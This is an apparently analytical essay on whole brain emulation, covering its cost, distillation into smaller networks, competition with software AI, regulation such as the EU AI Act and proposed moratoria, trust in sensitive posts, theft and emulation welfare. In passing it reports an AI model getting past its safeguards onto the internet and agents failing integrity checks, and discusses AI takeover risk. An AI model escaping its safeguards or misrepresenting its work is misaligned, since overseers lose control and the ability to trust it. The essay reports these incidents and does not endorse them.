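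The instability seems likely, but the figure of 4,000 years seems too high. At five times normal speed, a four-year lead gives 20 years, and the emulations have to share chips with the country's other computing. Salamon was also considering the case where emulations come first. If AGI comes first, emulated researchers have nothing left to destabilise, unless governments have stopped AI development and the emulations could restart it.

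### Compressing a person into a smaller network

Distillation is meant to make an emulation cheaper to run, not more capable. The makers run the full emulation, record its inputs and outputs, and train a smaller neural network to respond in the same way. If the small network could run on 15 H100s, roughly the number needed for the arithmetic in Carlsmith's central estimate, it would cost $30 an hour, far less than with any of the other methods.

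If the brain divides cleanly into regions, the makers could train a small network for each region on the signals that pass in and out of it, then join the networks together. At one spike per neuron per second, the emulation would supply about 86 billion spikes of training data every second. If the regions can't be separated, the makers have only her outward behaviour to train on, such as speech at two or three words a second. Copying each region also keeps some of the inner causes of her decisions, which a network trained on her words would lack.

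Words alone may be enough to distil a person's responses over short stretches. An hour of steady talking produces about 9,000 words, so a million words would take 111 hours and cost $4.4 million at normal speed, far less than the billions a scan would cost. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* offers a similar guess, that makers could distil a person's next few seconds of response without adding hugely to the cost of creating the emulation.

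The small network can also learn more from an emulation than from any record of a living person. A record shows the judge answering a question once, so no one can tell whether that answer was typical. The makers could restart the emulation from the same instant a hundred times, with slightly different random noise in its neurons, and see how often she gives each answer. The network would then learn her whole range of likely responses to a situation.

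Her development over years is much harder to capture because examples are so scarce. An hour of running her provides 3,600 examples of what she does in a second, but ten years of running her provides only one example of how she changes in ten years. At five times normal speed, that example would take two years to produce and cost about $700 million. The makers would need many such histories to find out how different experiences would change her, and a hundred would cost $70 billion.

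They might hope to avoid this by training the network on short stretches and then letting it keep running. But each response becomes part of what the network reacts to next, so small errors can build up. A network that gives slightly too much weight to confident witnesses would learn the wrong lesson from one trial, carry it into the next, and might be a noticeably different judge after a year. The makers couldn't detect this without a long run of the full emulation for comparison. The essay could not estimate how far distillation would go, and expressed much less confidence about long-term behaviour than about the next few seconds.

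He also thinks distilled emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI on general cognitive work, because a faithful copy of how someone thinks inherits the brain's inefficiencies. The distilled judge would need 15 chips, about as many as one copy of a leading language model. She would have to earn as much as that copy, which its developers would have been free to train for the work.

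Producing the training data may also do serious harm. If emulations have experiences, a hundred ten-year histories amount to a thousand years of someone's life, lived to train a smaller program. To learn how the judge behaves after a bereavement, or when someone tries to blackmail her, the makers would have to put a copy of her through it and make the copy believe it was real. They might then delete that copy and put another through a different loss. The living judge could consent to this before the scan, but each copy would face what she had only imagined, and telling it the truth would spoil the data. Making a distilled emulation that stayed faithful over decades would require the most of this treatment.

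### Competing with freely designed minds

All four methods begin with a human brain, and that may be too great a disadvantage. Suppose one firm uses only minds that stay compatible with human ones, while another designs minds freely. The second firm gives its minds a working memory of a million items (a person can hold about seven), the ability to split into several thinkers and rejoin, and an intuitive grasp of advanced mathematics. If the two compete for the same work, the second firm should win, and the first will have to copy its methods or close.

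Regulation could save the first firm by banning reckless redesign. Inspectors would need to tell permitted edits from forbidden ones, and the ban would have to hold everywhere the second firm might move because, as Shulman argued, a single country that refused to join could undermine it. He suggested that rival states could enforce such a treaty with joint teams of emulated inspectors, one from each side. The teams would send only short, public messages and would be regularly reset to a saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. This could work only after emulations existed and both sides trusted them, so enforcement would start late.

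The first firm could also survive if staying human-like put it at very little disadvantage. Its emulations might learn to improve themselves without losing their values, or leave their brains alone and rely on better tools. Either way, the human part would have to contribute something that a designed mind can't supply more cheaply. Estimates so far suggest that it wouldn't, and a living person can use the same tools for far less money. Emulations could conceivably improve themselves with almost no loss of their values, but nobody has proposed a method for a brain that doesn't rely on the testing described above.

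If most firms adopted human-compatible minds early and held most of the resources, their head start would help protect them. How long it protects them depends on how much faster a rival without such minds grows. If a human-compatible firm begins nine times as large as a rival that gains on it by 1% a year, the rival takes about 220 years to catch up. At 10% a year it takes 23 years, and if the rival's relative size doubles every year, it takes just over three. A head start is therefore useful only if staying human-like already slows growth very little, or if regulators use the time to close the rival down.

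Companies that build software AI already fill the role of the second firm. They hold most of the chips the two firms would compete for, and they never had to preserve a human mind. The human-compatible firm would enter late, probably by decades, and would need regulators to hold its rivals back while it caught up.

### How much likeness the owner can afford to lose

Copies of the judge stay much like her if they don't live apart for long, but even copying her and running her faster still leaves her about 40 times as expensive as a living professional. Selecting the best-trained copy might make her as good a judge as she could ever have been, but it wouldn't lower the rent. The companies wouldn't have seen that copy's training, though they could read its practice rulings. Editing is the only one of the four methods that might take her beyond human ability without replacing her brain. It is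 also the hardest to check, because a quick test misses the changes most likely to matter to the companies. Distilling her into a small network could cut her price to about $30 an hour, against $200 for a human professional, if such a small network worked. The network would be most like her in a short hearing and least like her after years on the job, which is roughly when a judge's character matters.

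A drug company that emulates its head of research can accept losing more of the original person, because it cares whether her experiments succeed. It could edit and distil the emulation as far as the results justified. But each step would make the emulation more like ordinary software AI, which the company could buy without scanning anyone.

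## How regulation could help or hinder emulations

Without government help, the judge's emulation would probably lose to software AI on both price and skill. Regulators could help her by slowing the development of software AI, most drastically through a moratorium, an enforced halt to building more capable systems. They could also burden her with rules that don't apply to software, such as those on killing someone to scan her brain or on paying a copy for its work. A rule aimed at software can also hurt her if it limits chips, because she needs so many.

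### Rules that slow software AI

In late 2026 some AI companies slowed their own work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building one, from November to January to make the model safer and more secure. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. OpenAI had paused much of its training and evaluation in September, after an internal model got past its safeguards and onto the internet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the company's smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November,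 as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes.

Nothing requires other companies to slow down. In September, six of them signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors at the White House, but it is voluntary. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that he wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors. He also wants the government to have the authority to halt work on any model too powerful to contain easily.

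These waits are too short to let emulations catch up. If software AI needed ten more generations to reach AGI, and a 90-day wait delayed each one by the full 90 days, AGI would arrive about two and a half years later. The real delay would probably be shorter. According to the forecasts described earlier, emulations are more than a decade behind, and closing a 12-year gap would take nearly 50 such waits.

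Two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, want to go much further. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass, with Republicans controlling Congress and President Trump resisting federal oversight. Sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterms have since made some safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times, though not necessarily this bill.

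A moratorium on development would leave existing models running, so software that could write a ruling for $3.60 would still be on sale at the same price the next day. The moratorium would help the judge compete on skill by holding software at a level she might beat in some disputes. It might also lower chip rents, since companies would need fewer chips for training, but chip owners could use the spare chips to run more copies of existing models.

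*The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) argues that stopping AI requires targeting the chips. This would raise costs more for emulations than for language models, because emulations use more chips. If scarcity added $1 an hour to the rent of each chip, a copy of a leading language model would cost $8 to $16 more an hour, and the emulated judge would cost $20,000 more an hour. A licensing requirement for large computing clusters would also apply to every emulation, while someone running a single copy of a language model could stay well below the limit.

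Licences for particular jobs could hurt her in a similar way. Suppose a licence to decide commercial disputes costs $10 million a year in testing and legal work. That adds $10 to the cost of each case for software that hears a million cases a year, but $200,000 for an emulation that hears 50, on top of the rent. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, one of Amodei's critics, argued similarly that when only large AI companies can afford to follow the rules, those companies can shut out everyone else.

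OpenAI's leaders suggest limiting how far a superintelligence can exceed human ability, with safeguards in place before systems cross each threshold. An unaltered emulation would stay within any such limit. But software within the limit could still do the judge's job better than she does, so the limit would protect her only from the most extreme competition.

### How the EU's AI Act might treat the judge

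The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is law, but no court or regulator has applied it to an emulation, so the analysis below is an interpretation of its text.

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The judge's emulation runs on chips, needs no step-by-step instructions, and turns evidence into decisions. Under the definition, a system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so even a copy that can't learn could qualify.

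It is unclear whether the emulation "infers" in the Act's sense. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, lists machine learning and logic-based methods as examples of techniques that enable inference, and excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The emulation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because her makers copied her from a biological brain and she learned the law through experience. But the list isn't exhaustive, and nobody wrote rules for how she weighs a witness's testimony, so she may still qualify.

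Her lawyers could argue that the machine only solves equations about cells, as a weather model solves equations about air, and that she does the inferring. This seems the weaker reading, because it would also exempt language models, whose chips only multiply numbers. The emulation would therefore probably count as an AI system, however human she seemed at the hearing.

That classification would hurt her most in her own profession. Annex III lists AI that helps courts apply the law to facts as high-risk. It also lists similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, which would probably include the two companies' private case. Article 14 would then require human overseers who could reverse her decisions or stop her with a button. Recital 61 adds that AI shouldn't replace human judges and that the final decision must remain human-driven. The companies wanted her to have the last word, but a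 living person would have to be able to overrule her. A July 2026 amendment postponed these high-risk duties to December 2027, still long before anyone could emulate her.

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks competently. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data but doesn't make it a condition, so an emulation might qualify. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

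It is unclear how this threshold applies to someone who was scanned rather than trained. Her sixty years of experience involved no floating-point operations, so on the natural reading they don't count towards it. Converting those years into computation wouldn't settle the matter, because the result depends on which estimate is used. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, sixty years comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the threshold. At the detailed brain model's 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the total is more than 2,000 times the threshold.

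Computation after the scan could count, however. Recital 111 includes all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Running the emulation to check its character presumably wouldn't count, but having it study new case law before its first hearing might. The detailed model would reach 10²⁵ operations in about eight days of such study, or in three to 14 months if it updated only active synapses.

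A distilled emulation would almost certainly cross the threshold, because even with the largest of those savings, a single ten-year history of training data would take about nine times the threshold amount of computation. The small network that costs $30 an hour could therefore face stricter rules than the full emulation that costs $40,000.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission might still designate the full emulation, which has about 170 trillion synapses, as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of parameters. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt, so the Act would do little to delay laboratory work. It also doesn't protect emulations, even if they can suffer.

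### Rules on scanning, copying and employing people

In many countries, a victim's consent is no defence to killing, so a team that preserved the judge's brain while she was alive could face a murder charge even if she had agreed to it. They could wait for her to die naturally, but she might have lost much of her skill by then, and brain tissue begins to deteriorate within minutes of death. Or they could work in a country that allows assisted dying, but they would usually need to find someone seriously ill. These restrictions shrink the pool of experts available for scanning, which limits how good the emulation can be.

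The copy might also have to consent. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. The living judge could agree to the whole plan, and her emulation could still refuse to hear cases. An investor who had spent $4 billion on the scan could not then use the emulation as a judge. This risk would make emulations harder to finance and give owners a strong incentive to scan people who rarely refuse anything.

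Bostrom and Shulman don't think consent is enough, partly because employers could copy one unusually compliant person until the copies formed a huge exploited class, each member of which had agreed to its conditions. Emulations that accept deletion, which Shulman expected competition to favour, would be an obvious example. Bostrom and Shulman also oppose making minds that would probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. A regulator who adopted both principles could forbid some of the cheapest ways to run an emulation.

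Failed copies raise the problem even before anyone has earned anything. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that uploading someone might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". The cost of a rule against deleting such people would depend on whether it required storing them or running them. At the prices given earlier, keeping one failed copy of the judge in storage would cost about $840,000 a year, while keeping her running would cost $350 million. Storage may be kinder if she is in distress, but it delays deciding whether anyone owes her a repair.

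Limits on copying would raise the cost of successful emulations too. Bostrom and Shulman argue that governments would have to regulate digital reproduction because a guaranteed income, for example, couldn't be sustained if the population could double at will. But copying spreads the cost of the scan over many emulations. If the law allowed only one running copy of the judge, the whole cost would fall on that copy, and she would cost about $86,000 an hour. If it also forbade replacing tired copies with rested ones, she would have to sleep, and each hour of an eight-hour working day would cost about $258,000.

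A minimum wage would hardly matter at these prices, but a $20 wage would raise the hourly cost of a distilled judge from $30 to $50. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether an emulation running at five times normal speed earns one hour's wage or five for each hour of clock time. Requiring employers to pay wages to emulations but not to software AI would widen the price gap that emulations already can't close.

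Ownership rules could help or hinder emulations. A ban on owning emulations would deter investors, though investors might still lend the judge the cost of her scan and collect repayments from her fees. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law may have to stop individual copies from selling the valuable skills they embody, so that someone still has a reason to pay for training. They also note that stealing a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. To detect abuse, they would let digital inspectors search private computers, report any crime and then discard their memories of everything else. This could protect both the emulation and her clients' secrets, but somebody would have to pay for the chips needed to run the inspectors.

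### A moratorium that might collapse

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations could help reduce the dangers of AI only if a global moratorium gives them time to arrive. It therefore models how much it would help to start work on emulation before AGI exists. The model assumes that AGI has arrived, governments have stopped further AI development, and builders need T months to finish an emulation. The moratorium has the same risk, h, of collapsing each month.

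The chance that it lasts T months is e^(−hT). Saving Δ months makes a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those Δ months, just before the builders finished. The chance of that is approximately:

hΔ × e^(−hT)

Saving time helps little if h, the monthly risk that the moratorium collapses, is tiny, because the builders would finish anyway. It also helps little if h is large, because the moratorium would collapse long before they finished. The gain is greatest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The essay takes T as 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months (Δ), so the gain is at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 percentage points. The essay lowers this to 0.3 points because h is unlikely to be exactly 1/T. Monthly risks of 1% and 30% would each give roughly 0.3 points.

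He then multiplies by the chance that the scenario happens at all. The table lists his inputs.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build an emulation after AGI | 12 months | Rough estimate from the laboratory steps |
| Time saved by $100 million | 0.3 months | Guess about how much early work AGI would leave useful |
| Gain in the chance of finishing in time | 0.3 points | The formula's maximum, reduced by judgement |
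| Emulations are useful in principle | 10% | Guess |
| World politics permits a moratorium, given that | 10% | Guess |
| Fall in existential risk if emulations arrive in time | 10 points | Guess that the author calls generous |

Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The two 10% guesses give a 1% chance of a world with both useful emulations and a moratorium. Multiplying all the estimates together implies that $100 million would lower existential risk by about three in a million.

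The 1% estimate is much less certain than the formula that produces it. If both guesses were 3%, the product would be about 0.1%, and if both were 30%, it would be 9%. The essay also defines "useful" narrowly: copies of trusted people must make the world safer in a way that nothing cheaper can. The judge could be useful to two companies without meeting that standard. In 2026, leading companies asked governments for powers to halt development. This is weak evidence that a moratorium is more likely, because they asked for temporary halts in one country, and a moratorium would have to be enforced everywhere.

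The 12-month figure also depends on when the moratorium starts. The essay assumes that AGI is available to speed up the neuroscience. If governments halt AI development before AGI, the builders lose that help, and even Schons's optimistic forecast puts a generic human emulation about 20 years away. A moratorium would need a monthly risk of collapse below 0.3% to have an even chance of lasting that long. If governments wait until AGI exists, they have to let it study how brains learn while preventing anyone from using the results to improve AI.

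The model is more useful for comparing policies than for making predictions. At the monthly risk that makes speed most valuable, the moratorium has a 37% chance of lasting the 12 months. Halving the risk would raise that to 61%, a far larger gain than the 0.9 points from the early research. An ethics review that added a year to the build would lower it to 14%. The calculation also stops when the emulations are finished, but a copy of the judge would need time to do useful work. Including a year for that would likewise lower the chance from 37% to 14%.

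It is also doubtful that the risk of a moratorium failing would stay constant. A moratorium might be weakest in its first months, before governments have set up an inspection agency, or it might weaken over time as chips spread and rivals learn to train powerful AI with less computing. If a treaty expired on a fixed date, finishing an emulation a week before then could matter enormously, but finishing it a year before might be hardly more useful.

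### Rival countries, and a ban that includes emulations

A moratorium in one country probably wouldn't last long enough for emulations to become useful. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, Freedom Bunker reports. If building an emulation takes a year or more even with AGI's help, an American halt would use up the whole lead by the time the first one worked. The United States would then have to choose between restarting AI development and relying on emulations that had only just begun to work. The bill from Sanders and Casar would make international agreements and export controls part of American policy, but rivals would still have to agree to stop.

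Emulation firms could move abroad too, scanning people in one country and running them in another. Bostrom and Shulman expect organisations whose members share a single goal to withstand action by any one government if they operate in several countries. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter copies that don't mind being deleted, so a government might have to punish whoever created them. But emulation is hard to hide, because a fast human scan needs thousands of microscopes and a running emulation needs a data centre. A stolen language model needs only 8 to 16 chips to run. An equally strict ban on both would therefore probably stop emulations more completely than software AI.

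Lawmakers might unintentionally ban emulations along with superintelligent software. The sponsors' summary of the Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a faithful emulation is designed to match a human. If the law counted the emulated judge as an AI system, her owner could face up to 20 years in prison, and the new agency's duties would include supervising her destruction. The Los Angeles Times describes the threshold as AI that "exceeds" human ability. Under that wording, the moratorium would spare her, and could give her a market, unless someone edited her to exceed human ability.

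Regulators would also have good reasons to include emulations deliberately. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the partial emulations that have to come first would give AI researchers dangerous new capabilities. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong page mostly agrees, but thinks some projects to map brain connections would do more good than harm. A moratorium could follow that distinction by allowing the mapping and restricting work on the rules by which synapses learn. But the judge's emulation needs those rules most, and they are also what AI developers would most like to have. A finished emulation could also be a threat, since Salamon and Shulman expected emulated researchers to speed up the design of AGI.

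These objections lower the essay's 1% estimate further, because its second guess covers whether a moratorium is possible, not whether it would exempt emulations. If half of all workable moratoriums also banned emulations, the estimate would fall to 0.5%. An exemption would have to allow research, scanning and the use of thousands of chips while software developers had to stop, and those developers would want to use the exemption too. A company could train an ordinary AI on the judge's rulings, call it a distilled emulation and apply for a permit. Inspectors would then need a way to test whether the AI was ever based on a brain and how much of the judge it preserved.

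## Demand for trusted and secure minds

Two companies trust the judge's emulation, which gives her an advantage that doesn't depend on price or regulation. Other buyers might care more about trust than cost, too. Employers and governments need reliable people for sensitive posts, such as guarding encryption keys or approving emergency changes to a power grid. States might pay for emulated scientists or officers who gave them an advantage over their rivals. Emulations would want protection from owners and thieves, which would add to their costs but might make clients more willing to trust them.

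### Why a known person might be easier to trust

Some AI agents have ignored the limits that people set for them. In September 2026, OpenAI paused much of its training after one of its models got past its safeguards and onto the internet. In the research tests by Lee and colleagues, most of the agents' papers failed an integrity check. These cases can't show how often an agent would betray an employer, but they are discouraging for someone filling a sensitive post, who wants to know how a candidate behaves under strong temptation and weak supervision.

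The judge has issued rulings for thirty years, and people who worked with her know what makes her angry and what she won't do for money. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists three reasons Bostrom gave in 2014 for considering emulation safer than other routes to AGI: people have long experience predicting other people, an emulation should inherit human motives and values, and the huge investment in scanning equipment should slow the arrival of emulation. Only the first two would matter to an employer.

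Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulations as "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". An aligned mind is one whose aims fit those of the people it serves. The report raises the hope that aligned emulations could make AGI less dangerous, provided that AGI doesn't arrive too soon and researchers can speed up emulation without creating other risks. Its closing discussion more cautiously calls emulations "potentially easier to align" than AGI.

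An emulation should be easiest to trust when it is a copy of the person relying on it. Suppose a finance minister could have a harmless scan and run the copy at five times her own speed. The copy could out-think her, but it would love her children and want her reforms to succeed, so she would have little reason to fear it. This is a good argument that a more capable mind can be loyal to a less capable one. A bolder claim, which nobody has proved, is that there is no other way to get such loyalty. The reasoning is that an AI could serve the minister well in every kind of decision only if its model of her were detailed enough to amount to an emulation, so aligning it would be a slower way of uploading her. But a good private secretary serves a minister without so detailed a model of her.

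Even the modest version has limited use. A sufficiently detailed scan kills the person scanned, so the copy would have no living minister to serve. If she did survive, she and the copy would grow apart, and the copy might come to resent her if it had to work constantly without pay. The argument also supports expecting the copy to be loyal to the minister, but not to her ministry. An employer who hires someone else's emulation gets only as much loyalty as that person would have given an employer.

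### Why the copy might not deserve that trust

Human values include greed and ambition, and people needed protection from one another long before AI existed. The reason to trust the judge is her own record, which she built while she had colleagues, a reputation to protect and higher courts that could overturn her rulings. Her emulation might hold a post with none of these restraints, while knowing that its owner could delete it.

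*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues for choosing the first person to be emulated carefully, because the emulation will start with that person's values and influence later emulations. The paper also predicts that any emulation will become superintelligent, but an unaltered brain running at five times normal speed wouldn't necessarily be. Careful selection still matters, because an emulation could misuse an encryption key without being superintelligent.

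The judge's record is evidence about her emulation only if the copying worked. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a small error in the scan or the update rules has damaged the emulation's honesty. Then a client can't be more than 90% confident in the emulation, even if the judge has a spotless thirty-year record.

Testing could restore some of that confidence. The buyer could start the emulation from the same saved moment 1,000 times and stage a slightly different bribe each time. If it refused them all, he could be 95% confident that it would accept no more than about three in 1,000 such offers. A living candidate couldn't take this test, because she would remember the first bribe and guess that the others were staged. But at an hour each, the tests would cost $40 million, while the same number of hours with a leading language model would cost $16,000 to $32,000 in chip rent. Neither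 set of tests would reveal much about a temptation the testers hadn't thought of.

An AI's internal states may also be easier to understand than an emulation's. Engineers could record every value in either kind of mind, since both run on computers. But researchers have at least begun to link patterns inside language models to what the models are doing, whereas nobody knows what a plan to betray an employer looks like in 86 billion neurons. Developers can also retrain a model when they find a fault, while correcting a fault in the judge would mean editing her, which could change her values.

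Her clients would have to trust whoever runs the computers, too. Suppose she would find for the supplier in the companies' dispute in 5% of runs, depending on random noise in her neurons. For $80 million, a corrupt operator could run the 100-hour case 20 times, which would give him a 64% chance of at least one ruling for the supplier. He could deliver that ruling and delete the others. An expert would find no sign of tampering, because every word would be hers. The same trick works with software AI and costs far less, but it is impossible with a living judge. To prevent it, both companies would need to guard the machine and keep a record of every run.

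### What trust would have to be worth

Suppose a power company needs someone on duty at all hours, or 8,760 hours a year, who can block an emergency change to the grid. Roughly five living people could share the work, at a total cost of about $1.75 million a year if they are paid $200 an hour. An emulation at $40,000 an hour would cost about $350 million. Running it at five times normal speed wouldn't reduce the cost, because the company would still need it on duty for all 8,760 hours.

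| Cover for one post at all hours | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| One copy of a leading language model | $140,000 to $280,000 |
| A distilled emulation at $30 an hour | $263,000 |
| One living person on duty | $1.75 million |
| Two living people on duty | $3.5 million |
| An emulation, with rested copies replacing tired ones | $350 million |
| Emulations that work eight hours a day and sleep | $1.05 billion |

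The company would therefore have to value the emulation's trustworthiness at nearly $349 million a year more than that of living staff. Suppose a betrayal would cost the company $10 billion, and living staff have a 1% chance of committing one in any year. A perfectly loyal emulation would save an average of $100 million a year, less than a third of the extra cost. At that 1% risk, the emulation would be worth buying only if a betrayal cost about $35 billion or more.

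Putting a second living person on duty is a much cheaper way to reduce the risk. If neither can act without the other's approval, and each has an independent 1% chance of turning traitor in a given year, the chance that both do is one in 10,000. The average loss falls to $1 million a year, so even a perfect emulation could save at most that much. People can collude, so the real risk would be higher, but software can monitor them for collusion, and the emulation's price would pay for 200 living people on duty at once. A second copy of the same emulation would add much less security, since a bribe that worked on one copy would probably work on the other.

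Foresight Institute also summarises a talk by Jacob Cannell, who argued that emulations will be economically viable only if their total cost is no higher than AGI's. A buyer who refuses to give a post to software is an exception, but that buyer can usually hire a person. The distilled emulation in the table is cheaper than living staff, but anyone who chose it for its trustworthiness would be relying on a small network that had learned to respond like someone trustworthy.

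### Whether rival states would pay

Rivalry between states gives each government a reason to put its next billion dollars into software AI rather than brain emulation. A state trying to get ahead of a rival mostly wants more research, done sooner, and the chips that run one emulated physicist could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading language model. The government would also have to wait for the emulation, probably for a year or more after AGI, while its rival went on improving software. A government could still conceivably pay $350 million a year for one exceptional mind, since governments already spend billions on weapons they hope never to use.

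*NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites a workshop that judged emulation to be potentially the most effective way for neuroscience to make AI safer, but also the least technically feasible. A government with decades to spare might take that risk, but one that feared losing a race within five years probably wouldn't.

States might fund the early stages of emulation anyway, because partial emulations could improve software AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that keeping the results secret wouldn't make the work useful for safety, because a small isolated group probably couldn't work out how to align AGI by itself. In a military programme, secrecy might not keep the results from AI developers, who could be working for the same ministry. The programme could then lose its funding once it had supplied the parts useful for AI, long before it produced an emulated person.

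A few military roles might suit an emulation. With half an hour's warning of a missile attack, an emulated adviser running at five times normal speed would have two and a half hours to think. A president who wouldn't take advice from software might value such an adviser. But the adviser would depend on a large data centre, which an enemy would have good reason to attack first.

Autocrats might be the most eager customers. A dictator needs generals and police chiefs capable enough to run the country, which makes each of them capable of removing him. He might trust copies of himself more. Fifty copies would need a million chips and cost about $17.5 billion a year, which the ruler of a large country could probably afford. But every copy would share his ambition and remember being in charge. If he took power by betraying his predecessor, the copies would remember doing that too, and they might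 do the same to him.

Demand from states could also appear suddenly. Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also thought, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them might be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

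Growth in software AI has made the late arrival of emulation more dangerous in the way they feared. Today the world's AI chips could run only a few hundred full emulations. If someone later found a way to fit a useful emulation onto 15 chips, the same chips could run about a million. No state could commandeer all those chips, but one that made the discovery in secret could create a large emulated workforce before its rivals changed their plans. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that uploading could cause humanity to lose control of the world, and calls for serious attention to it before the technology exists.

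### Theft, forced copying and secret servers

Eckersley and Sandberg think much of the danger of brain emulation depends on whether defenders or attackers have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal. Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on security, because openness makes emulation safer when the computers running it are secure but may make it more dangerous when they aren't. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research because they see some reasons to expect that security is achievable.

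*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict, and concludes that it will help attackers in some respects and defenders in others. So a plan to put emulations in sensitive posts can't assume that the computers running them will be secure.

The judge's size gives her some protection from theft. Copying her 3.5 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about a month, and somebody might notice. A thief who succeeded would still need thousands of chips to run her, though he could store her for $70,000 a month and wait for cheaper hardware. A distilled version small enough for 15 chips would be cheaper to run but easier to steal, because it would hold at most 1.2 terabytes, which the same connection could carry in 16 minutes.

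A stolen copy would endanger every other copy. The thief could question it about a secret, restore it to its earlier state when it refused, and try again with a better lie. A thousand one-hour attempts would cost $40 million, and the copy would remember none of the previous ones. The thief could then use whatever approach worked on the copy still serving as the judge. Her owner couldn't protect her by changing her character without losing what the clients were paying for.

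An attacker may not need to steal her. Anyone who could send her enough questions and read the answers could train a model to predict her, and then practise on the model. Encrypting her brain data wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker would learn from her answers.

For the emulated person, theft could mean waking up in a stranger's computer with no way to leave or call for help. Forced copying by a legitimate owner is nearly as bad. An emulated judge might agree to hear one case and find that fifty copies of her are hearing others. If a copy refused, the owner could keep resetting it and rewording the request until it agreed, so its agreement would mean very little.

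*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, raises the fear that a person's mind could be run on a system controlled by someone who doesn't have that person's interests at heart. The fear may be greater for people who believe that the emulation would be them. This is also a problem for employers, because the careful, far-sighted people they would most like to copy may be the least willing to take the risk.

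In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) borrows a definition that explains why an emulation is in such a weak position. One person is extremely vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can provide it, and he is free to withhold it. The judge needs computing time to exist. She would be less vulnerable if several independent suppliers could provide it, or if her owner could refuse it only for stated reasons.

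To show when it would be wrong to create such a person, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with an implant that lets someone else change its personality or kill it at any time. Accepting the offer seems fine if everyone always acts justly, and monstrous if everyone is a sadist. Real people fall in between, so Chomanski concludes that whether it is wrong depends on whether institutions give people an incentive to treat such a person decently.

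He doubts that official inspectors would be enough, because they are no more virtuous than owners. He cites studies that found no improvement in children's wellbeing from mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations. He proposes competing protection agencies instead. An emulation would pay an agency part of its earnings for protection, and could switch to a rival if the agency did badly. The agencies would also look for mistreated emulations, since each would be a possible customer. Alternatively, emulations could choose their citizenship, and countries would compete to protect them in return for taxes.

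This might work for a well-paid emulation whose owner lets it call an agency. It offers much less to a stolen copy, which has no income and may not know that agencies exist. Even the judge would have to earn $40,000 an hour before she had anything left for protection. It would be better if the living judge signed a contract before her scan, covering every later copy and naming someone to check on them. Chomanski suggests such contracts for cases where the emulation is the same person as the original, but the judge could equally make one for the benefit of someone new, as parents do for a child.

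Secret servers are harder to deal with. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, argues that a hostile emulation's power use and hardware purchases would reveal it. Chomanski similarly suggests that agencies could find hidden laboratories by monitoring energy use. Both are probably right about a full emulation, which needs about 13 megawatts. But a distilled one on 15 chips would use about 10 kilowatts, no more than a few electric kettles, and its owner could do anything to it unobserved.

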